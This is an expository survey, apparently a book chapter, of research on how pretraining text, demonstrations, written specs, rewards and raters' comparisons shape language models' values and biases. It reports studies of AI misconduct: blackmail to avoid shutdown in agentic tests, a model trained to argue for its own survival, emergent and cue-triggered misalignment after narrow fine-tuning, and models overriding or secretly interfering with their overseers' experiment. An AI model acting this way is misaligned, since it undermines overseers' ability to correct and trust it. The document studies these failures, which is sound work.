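Tice and colleagues pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from text filtered with a blocklist, which removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals of intelligent nonhuman characters, together 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

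The test had 4,174 two-option questions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, and the team held back the rest to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any later training.

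| AI-related text in pretraining | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Only the comparison between ordinary and filtered text measures the influence of what people themselves wrote about AI. The difference is sizable, at 14 to 18 percentage points, but the filter removed neutral and friendly discussion along with the hostile kind, so hostile portrayals may not account for all of it. The ordinary model chose the aligned option slightly more often than the 50 percent expected by chance, and extra stories of bad AIs only brought it down to chance.

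The documents about good AIs had a much larger effect, and their similarity to demonstrations explains this more simply than a change in AI's reputation does. Many of them describe an AI that considers the bad option, rejects it and has reasons for doing so, which makes them closer to demonstrations than to the commentary and science fiction on the web.

All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behavior easier for later training to target, as in the work on toxic text.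 If so, a company that removed documents about badly behaved AIs from its data could make its later training harder.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested the same documents on a model the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. It added about 340 million tokens of them during midtraining, a stage between the bulk of pretraining and the later stages, and then trained the model on reasoning tasks without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. On more realistic chat tests, documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs had similar effects, and both left the model behaving at least as well as one that had seen neither. On tasks where the model acts on its own, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suspects that the documents made alignment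 failures more salient to the model without determining whether it would behave well or badly.

Midtraining may be too late. Minder and colleagues tested timing with a different kind of text. They had a language model comment briefly on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, half of which were harmful, in the first-person voice of an assistant with a written set of values. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another only near the end. Both were then tested on dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report or hide them. The model that had the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the other. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the difference was only 4 points.

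Tice and colleagues had found that timing mattered much less. Their finished assistant made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time when they added documents in the last 1 percent of base training, and 13.2 percent of the time when the documents were spread throughout pretraining. Both results may be right, since a model learns different things from a story about an AI than from running moral commentary on ordinary documents. On the dilemmas, the advantage of early comments also depended on SFT with answers in the same voice as the comments. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones in helping the model resist tricks meant to draw out harmful answers.

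In a trial at the smaller scale, Minder and colleagues let the model learn from the comments on harmful documents but not from the documents themselves. Its score on a test of the written values fell close to that of a model trained without comments. The model seems to have needed to learn from the harmful documents too for the comments on them to be effective.

Even when such training works, a small number of later examples can undo it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about fictional AI clerks who assign trading runs to crews and follow a fair-allocation charter whatever the price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed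 the charter 90 percent of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time.

In conversation, however, the altered model still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. The rules were fictional and most conditions had a single training run, so the exact percentages may not apply to values that appear throughout much of human writing.

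### Stories and reports about people

Most pretraining text is about people, not AI, but two fine-tuning experiments suggest that a model can pick up habits from this text too. In one, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that the resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9 percent.

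The assistant picked up more traits from characters who resembled it. When helpful and dismissive characters had different quirks, it mostly acquired the helpful characters' quirks. It even picked up more from characters with ties to elite universities than from otherwise identical characters with ties to less selective ones. An openly vicious forum post may therefore affect an assistant's conduct less than a story about a courteous professional who holds a grudge.

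Text can also shape how a model treats its users. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on different sets of synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The sets covered the same 1,625 tasks and differed only in the motive they gave the users. The copy trained on the set in which users mostly exploit others inferred bad intent in 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other copies.

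Kumar and colleagues also had the models play a trust game, in which a player sends some of $10 to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The suspicious copy sent 8 cents on average to a person with a record of keeping nearly everything. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, so it had learned to distrust people rather than to be cautious with money in general.

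Both experiments trained finished assistants on concentrated model-written text. They show that a model can learn a grudge or a suspicion from description alone, but they don't measure how much of either it learns from the mixed and contradictory text of the web.

### Pretraining inside the reward model

Pretraining also affects the reward models trained on preference comparisons, because developers usually build them from language models already trained on a great deal of human writing.

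Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for traces of human-written pretraining text in ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then checked how each model ranked words from two lists compiled by psychologists, one of "agency" words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and one of "communion" words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

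Across 27 positive wordings of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized. On average, communion words made up 5 of the top ten answers for Gemma and 3.7 for Llama, but agency words made the top ten only for Llama. One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

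The underlying language models, in both their chat and base versions, showed the same tilt in the probabilities they gave these words. Christian and colleagues did not identify the texts responsible. One-word answers also differ greatly from advice about a friend's novel, but they allowed the researchers to check every possible answer.

The team trained its own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings to test whether preference comparisons reduce the difference. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely close the gap. That many pairs did not largely close it for reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family with an even stronger tilt toward communion. A Llama and Gemma pair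 that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write and may also have preserved its leanings.

These results show that, with a real reward model, pretraining influences both factors in the formula for preference optimization, in which the new probability is proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward / β). In the example of the missed party, pretraining could influence only the starting probability, because the rewards came straight from the raters' choices. Lowering β lets the assistant move further from the starting model, but it also gives more weight to a reward that pretraining has shaped. Two companies that start from different pretrained models could therefore buy the same judgments from the same raters and still train their assistants toward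 somewhat different values.

### Open and covert prejudice

Racial prejudice in a language model can be overt, when the model links bad traits to a group named in the prompt, or covert, when it links them to the way members of the group speak. Hofmann and colleagues measured the covert kind in 2024 by adapting a test from the 1960s, in which people hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. They gave models tweets in African American English or Standard American English and measured the probability the models assigned to various descriptions of the writer. Models trained with RLHF appeared to have the strongest covert prejudice.

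Those were finished products that differed in much more than RLHF, so in *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did the preference training themselves. They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: DPO; ORPO, which needs neither a reward model nor a reference model; and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. The comparisons came from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

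For tweets matched in meaning, the covert score of a trait such as "brilliant" is an average over pairs of tweets:

score = average of log [p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | Standard American English)]

A score of 0 means that dialect makes no difference, and a score of 0.2 means that the trait is typically about 22 percent more likely after African American English. For the overt score, the researchers replaced the tweets with explicit racial labels.

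The base model linked both very flattering and very unflattering traits to African American English and neutral ones to Standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much, nor did longer DPO training or other preference data. Another base model, Mistral 7B, started with a distinctly different pattern, which DPO also left largely in place. In a test with tweets that did not match in meaning, almost every version linked African American English to less prestigious jobs, though the tweets' content may have contributed. Overt associations were easier to change than these.

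SFT made both covert and overt bias harder to change. When Barnhart and colleagues applied DPO directly to the base model, covert trait scores on matched tweets shifted by an average of 0.175 and overt ones by −0.365. When they first applied SFT on 100,000 general instruction examples, the shifts were 0.053 and −0.032. The team concludes that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. This conclusion rests mainly on one base model and one SFT dataset, and the average shift in covert job scores did not shrink in the same way. The shifts that SFT prevented were also not necessarily improvements, since a shift of 0.175 toward African American English isn't a shift toward 0.

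On this evidence, preference comparisons change the open expression of prejudice more readily than its covert form, and they don't reliably eliminate either. Every model in the study's overt test still associated African Americans with unfavorable traits. Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own assistant version, had much heavier training, with mixed results. Its covert scores depended less on how flattering a trait was, but nearly all traits had become more strongly linked to Standard English.

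The format of a comparison probably explains part of this. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and can reject a slur in one of them. Covert prejudice shows only across prompts, when a model describes two speakers differently though they said the same thing, so no single comparison reveals it. If neither answer in a pair is less prejudiced, training on that pair doesn't reduce the prejudice, much as balanced comparisons left political leanings in place in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Barnhart and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the preference examples into African American English. Training on the translations changed the scores somewhat, but the pattern from pretraining remained.

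## What demonstrations teach, and why reasons matter

The tests of covert prejudice showed that habits from pretraining can outlast preference training. Developers can also try to replace a habit directly by writing answers that show a better one and training the model to reproduce them. The first experiments suggested that very few answers would be enough.

### Small sets of good answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tried this on GPT-3 at OpenAI. They first wrote down positions on eight groups of sensitive topics. On human characteristics, for example, the model was to oppose unhealthy beauty standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with these positions. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing,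 and the other ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?"

Raters who did not know which model wrote each answer judged the fine-tuned models' answers closer to the positions than GPT-3's, and the gain grew with model size. A control model, fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, fell between the two on toxicity, so good prose alone explained part of the improvement. Fine-tuning also changed how the models completed sentences about women. Words about motherhood and anatomy gave way to personality words such as "Independent", but also to "Tomboy", which Solaiman and Dennison counted as a new bias. They acknowledged that their positions reflected a single, American cultural perspective.

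Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, 750 of them from community forums such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without any preference training. Crowd workers judged its answers at least as good in 65 percent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4.

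If that were true of morals, a few decent answers would bring out decency the model already had. LIMA's safety results give this only weak support. Its training set included 13 harmful or toxic requests, each answered with a careful full or partial refusal. The model then responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit, so it had apparently learned how to write a refusal better than when to refuse.

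Success in comparisons can also hide such gaps. *LIMA*'s main evidence was that people liked the answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 math problems. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-style model's answers, even though that model got many math questions wrong.

### Examples of right conduct, with and without reasons

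By 2025 companies were worried about models that act on their own, and the shortcomings of plain examples had become easier to measure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in agentic misalignment tests. In one test, the model has the goal of serving American interests, learns from company emails that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down, and also learns that he is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that it was questionable, "an ethical gray area", but went ahead because the goal mattered more.

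The team suspected a gap in Claude's training, since nearly all of its safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The team argues that in an unfamiliar situation, the model falls back on pretraining and treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved considerably more in a research sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

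The obvious remedy was to train the model on examples of good conduct in similar situations. Claude generated scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and a judge model discarded every transcript in which the AI did so. Supervised fine-tuning on the roughly 10,000 remaining transcripts (about 30 million tokens) lowered the misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 percent. This rate is the average across three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

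Selecting the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude, had a poor sense of proper conduct in such settings. The result points to a weakness in preference comparisons, since a preference model used mainly to judge chats was worse at judging an AI acting alone than a language model simply told to look for misconduct.

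The team then kept the same kind of situation but changed the answers. It generated transcripts with an extra instruction telling Claude to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty, act transparently, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving final decisions to people. It deleted the instruction before training so that the model would learn to answer this way without it. Training on these transcripts cut misconduct to about 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 percent.

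Two sample transcripts show the difference. In one from the plain set, an AI that inspects ships' propellers can sabotage a rival system. It analyzes the situation at length but rejects sabotage in only a sentence or two. In one generated with the extra instruction, an AI could alter performance data to save its position. It explains that this would be falsification, notes that the metric is unfair, and decides to raise the problem through proper channels. Both AIs behave well, but only the second transcript gives a model much explanation of why. The reasons appear in the visible answer because the team had turned off the model's private reasoning.

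However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The extra instruction also told Claude to oppose deception and defer to people, so the better transcripts probably expressed different values as well as more reasoning.

### Advice to people as training for conduct

In the most efficient dataset, users rather than the AI faced the temptation. They described dilemmas in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight, and Claude advised them. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more than 10 percent of the network without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a figure, asks what went wrong in that incident, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

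Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. In the Kyle scenario, the model trained on the advice listed five options, rejected blackmail as "manipulative and unethical", and accepted the shutdown because the company had chosen it through a legitimate process.

This result is more informative than a low score after training on near-copies of the test, because here the training differed from the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The model trained on advice also did better than those trained on near-copies in a broader automated assessment. Training on near-copies can therefore make a test less useful as a warning without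 making the model much safer.

The advice format alone was not enough either. Claude wrote the prompts and a first set of answers, guided by passages from its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant passage more closely. The misconduct rate was about 1 percent with this final rewrite and 19 percent without it, compared with 22 percent originally. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' prompts, raised the rate only to 2 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

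The first drafts taught very little, although they came from the same model with similar guidance. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behavior alone, and that doing both works best. Their results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that careful answers teach more than hasty ones. Rewriting an answer can change its recommendation and tone as well as its reasons, and the team did not test these changes separately.

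### Documents and stories about character

If advice works because it teaches principles, a model might also learn those principles by reading about them. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with synthetic document training, in which a model continues pretraining on model-written texts. Some were imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts discussing the constitution. Others were stories that show AIs behaving well and narrate what the characters think and feel.

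Training on a large set of documents that emphasized stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is higher than the earlier 22 percent because these figures come from the blackmail test alone, on models that had only a little generic chat training after the documents. Many of the stories showed the AI setting a boundary or coping with criticism in an ordinary difficult conversation. The team designed them to model good mental health but doesn't know whether that matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

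The documents taught the constitution's contents better than chats that conveyed the same information. The team thinks this is because a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat may teach it only that the assistant tends to say such things. But the model did not fully adopt what it learned as its own view. Its answers still differed depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

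To see whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning. Three had already been trained on the constitution documents, and two of those had also been trained on high-quality demonstrations. The advantage from the documents and demonstrations lasted, but this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. The researchers explicitly don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

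The earlier OpenAI experiment used stories about well-behaved AIs, which made no consistent difference on realistic tests. Those stories did not explain a company's principles for its own model. OpenAI listed documents about a model's intended behavior among the alternatives still to try.

### The cheese experiment

Demonstrations don't show the reasons behind an answer, so a model could extend them to new situations in different ways. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) steered how a model generalizes by training it on synthetic documents about its "spec", a written description of how it should behave and why. They did this training between pretraining and fine-tuning.

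In their simplest example, the demonstrations are chats in which an assistant states its cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. Someone might share these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or just because they like how those cheeses taste. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

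The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese chats had a weaker effect. The demonstrations thus strengthened a value that they did not specify, and the earlier documents determined which value.

The team then applied the method to more serious conduct. The new spec explained why fear of shutdown can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations. In the tests, the model ran a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The table gives average misconduct rates for two open Qwen models.

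| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The advantage depends partly on how many demonstrations a developer uses. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that the documents let models reach a given level of conduct with roughly 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations. But on Qwen3-32B, enough demonstrations with written-out reasoning did just as well. Both methods brought misconduct close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

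Li and colleagues also asked whether a spec should explain its rules or contain more of them. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules of the same total length as the explanations. Both additions improved conduct, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20 percent of cases with bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations.

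### Whether the reasons do the work

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the role of reasons in a setting where they could control the wording. They began with a behavior that has no moral content, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on solved math problems with boxed answers, then asked it about other things, such as gift ideas. It boxed its answers 10 percent of the time. When each training answer began with "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate rose to 94.5 percent.

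So far this supports the case for reasons, though the sentence is more a policy than a reason. But when the researchers replaced it with "This is one question from a larger set of problems," the boxing rate was still 62.5 percent, and they have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5 percent, so the content of the original sentence mattered, but much of the gain can come from text that explains nothing. Any study that adds reasons to training answers and finds better behavior needs a control that uses filler text instead, and *Teaching Claude Why* reports none.

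A second experiment, closer to morality, used training data that gave everyday advice about food, pets or pest control. In one version, GPT-4.1 had rewritten the answers to express concern for animal suffering. Another version made the same recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons for them. The model trained on the first version expressed more concern for animals on new questions. This is better evidence than the boxing result that the stated reasons matter, because the advice was the same in both versions. However, the judge scored how much concern the answers expressed, which is close to what the training answers demonstrated, and no test checked whether the model would act on that concern.

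Explanations help a model generalize bad traits as well as good ones. The researchers trained a model to value its own continued operation, using answers that either explained its personal stake or gave only operational reasons for keeping it running. The version trained on the personal stake argued most strongly for its survival in new scenarios. As a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, it kept recommending itself to a user who had repeatedly asked for a short incident note.

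De la Fuente and Conmy also examined models that Li and colleagues had released, and found side effects that the original study had not measured. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Qwen3-32B scored about 70 percent. The version trained on Claude-written demonstrations scored 46 percent, and the version that had also read the documents scored 57 percent. Mixing about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts into the training data from the start recovered most of the loss and kept misconduct low. Adding such answers afterward restored the science score but brought back much of the misconduct.

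In a further test, both released models received more training on harmless material. At the worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88 percent of its improvement in conduct, while the model trained on the documents first had lost 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the idea that training on documents helps good conduct last through later training.

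Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. SFT on model-written advice worked, even in tests with tools, long conversations and an adversarial auditor, none of which appeared in the training data. When training on documents, the team spent weeks without good results and often damaged the model's abilities before finding a version that worked. The early models could list the intended traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

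The same team found that a model copies patterns nobody meant to teach. In one dataset, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### The same lessons taught through rewards

These results could be due to imitation or to the content of the training material. Kutasov and colleagues say they mostly used SFT because it is quicker to experiment with, and that the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. This suggests that what a model learns to value depends more on the content of training than on the method, though they give no figures for the reinforcement learning effects.

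OpenAI has found that rewards alone, without earlier training on synthetic documents, can improve a model's behavior broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare into ordinary reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating on tasks, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Training on health conversations alone improved behavior outside health, and training that left out health and science still improved the health results.

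Google DeepMind also tried a variant of DPO, pairing each good answer with one the model had written without the trait in its instructions. This sometimes worked slightly better than SFT, but not consistently, and the training was harder to keep stable, so the team decided it wasn't worth using.

These results come from different models and data, so they aren't a controlled comparison of the two methods. They also provide little evidence about ordinary human raters. DeepMind designed the good answer in each of its pairs, so the reward was built to match intended conduct rather than fitted to what people happen to choose.

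### Emergent misalignment

The effects of bad demonstrations can also spread beyond the task demonstrated. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. The original model never gave misaligned answers to those questions.

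Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the insecure code but had users request it for educational purposes. The broad misconduct did not appear on the original tests. The same code teaches something different when it answers an honest request than when it deceives a user, much as the same cheese preferences taught different values.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the good reason confined the misbehavior to certain contexts but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version behaved well on the standard questions but misbehaved at a significant rate when the prompt contained cues from training, such as a statement that the task was educational.

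Other common remedies had the same weakness. The team trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 25 percent when it was told to format its answer as a Python string. Models trained on up to 10,000 helpful and honest chats after the insecure code also passed the standard tests but failed when the prompt resembled code.

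In one version of a recipe dataset, 20 percent of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. GPT-4o trained on this version gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to a user who was bored on a road trip. It had learned to be malicious when the topic involved fish, even outside recipes.

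In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect with reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so it isn't limited to imitation. This again suggests that the content of the training matters more than the method.

One explanation is that the model treats bad examples as evidence about the character it is playing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some support for this. It identified a small set of internal directions, present before fine-tuning, that bad training data from four unrelated domains had in common. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misconduct from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training produced misconduct at rates of up to 45.4 percent. On this account, the model learns the malicious character during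 pretraining, and a few bad demonstrations activate it.

That explanation is still in dispute, as is the robustness of the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment with narrow training, and at first a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately. Most of that quick reversal depended on differences in answer length. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, further training could move the models back and forth between good and bad behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and it describes why narrow training has such broad effects as an open question.

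The conditional cases are the most troubling for someone who trains a model on good conduct. If a model can show bad habits only when certain cues are present, its good habits may depend on cues too, and a test that shares those cues with the training data will overstate how well the training generalized. Anthropic's advice dataset did well partly because it shared so few features with the tests.

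### Fictional tests and model-written answers

Much of the direct evidence that teaching reasons helps comes from Anthropic's models and researchers, including those in its fellowship program. DeepMind's work is the main check from another large developer, and it confirms the value of advice more clearly than the value of documents. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently.

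Nearly all the tests use fictional scenarios, and success on the old ones hasn't carried over to every new one. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company whose researchers planned to remove another model's ability to report on itself. The model under test had objected on welfare grounds, and its colleagues had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model with the newer training, interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20. Both told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in secret in 11 of 20 runs.

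Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and tuned the scenario to some of the models, so the counts can't be used to rank the models or predict everyday behavior. But these cases differ from blackmail for self-preservation because the Claude models acted openly on a moral objection and overrode the people in charge. A model that has learned to reason about ethics may act on its own conclusions when it should only argue for them, though the study doesn't show that the newer training caused this. Anthropic also found recklessness and biased reasoning outside simulations, in Claude models that gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. It said that its tests before release had not indicated misalignment that severe.

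The other limit is who wrote the training examples. A professional writer wrote the PALMS answers, and LIMA's came mostly from people on the internet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, people wrote the constitution and the instructions, but Claude wrote the dilemmas, the advice and the revisions. A teacher model can also pass on traits that nobody chose. The experiments show that a model can learn a good deal from explained examples, but they show much less about what it learns from human conduct. Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison with human answers to the same dilemmas, so it is unknown whether thoughtful human advisers would have taught Claude more or less than its own revised drafts did.

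## What raters' choices record about their values and weaknesses

Public collections of preference comparisons reveal more about people than Claude's advice does, because people made the choices in the best-known collections. The 55 percent rate at which raters picked flattery over candor in the missed-party example was an assumption. Researchers can estimate such rates from real comparisons, and the rates vary a good deal with who the raters are and what task they have.

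### Who compares the answers

Much of the research uses three datasets. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection on helpfulness and harmlessness, paid crowdworkers acted as users and picked the answer they found more helpful. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is an open website where people ask two models, usually different ones, the same question and vote for the answer they prefer. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries held conversations about values and chose among four answers at a time.

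A conversation about skipping a friend's party would put the rater in a different position in each dataset. On Chatbot Arena, she votes on answers to her own question, so any flattery is directed at her. A crowdworker for HH-RLHF may be imagining the party and the offended friend. An annotator for Community Alignment starts the conversation herself, but only after reading an instruction that prompts her to think about values.

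The conversations differ too. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sampled all three datasets and kept the conversations in which the user made a claim. The percentages below are the shares of those conversations containing each kind of claim.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Paid crowdworkers | Visitors to a website | Annotators in five countries |
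| Answers per choice | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Factual claims | 92% | 86% | 59% |
| Moral or interpersonal claims | 13% | 18% | 30% |
| Claims about the user's own character | 13% | 10% | 37% |

Raters can express a preference only about something on which the answers differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, show that these differences depend on how the answers were produced. They compared Community Alignment with PRISM, another dataset whose annotators were asked to hold conversations guided by values. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 models, and on abortion or religion those answers differed mainly in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with "diverse values", and these differed in substance, such as whether they raised social justice or took an optimistic view. If every answer to a moral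 question takes the same side, the dataset records nothing about raters' views on that question, even if it contains many moral conversations. The distance between the values in chosen and rejected answers, called the value gap, limits what comparisons can teach about values.

### How consistent the choices are

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Attempts to predict raters' choices in the HH-RLHF dataset level off at about the same accuracy. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained partly on this dataset. The model still gave the rejected answer a higher score in 26 percent of the pairs.

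Many of these pairs were probably hard to choose between. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each answer was helpful and whether it was harmless, and in 73 percent of pairs both answers got the same marks. Yes-or-no marks don't capture small differences, but the researchers also read pairs and often couldn't tell the answers apart.

Close calls don't explain all the disagreements with raters. Revel and colleagues also used a version of the reward model from before its training on HH-RLHF. Where both versions agreed with the raters and GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters 86 percent of the time. Where both versions disagreed with the raters, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters only 34 percent of the time. The models apparently share a standard for what is helpful and harmless that some raters didn't follow. Those raters may have been careless, or they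 may have cared about something that the two marks don't capture.

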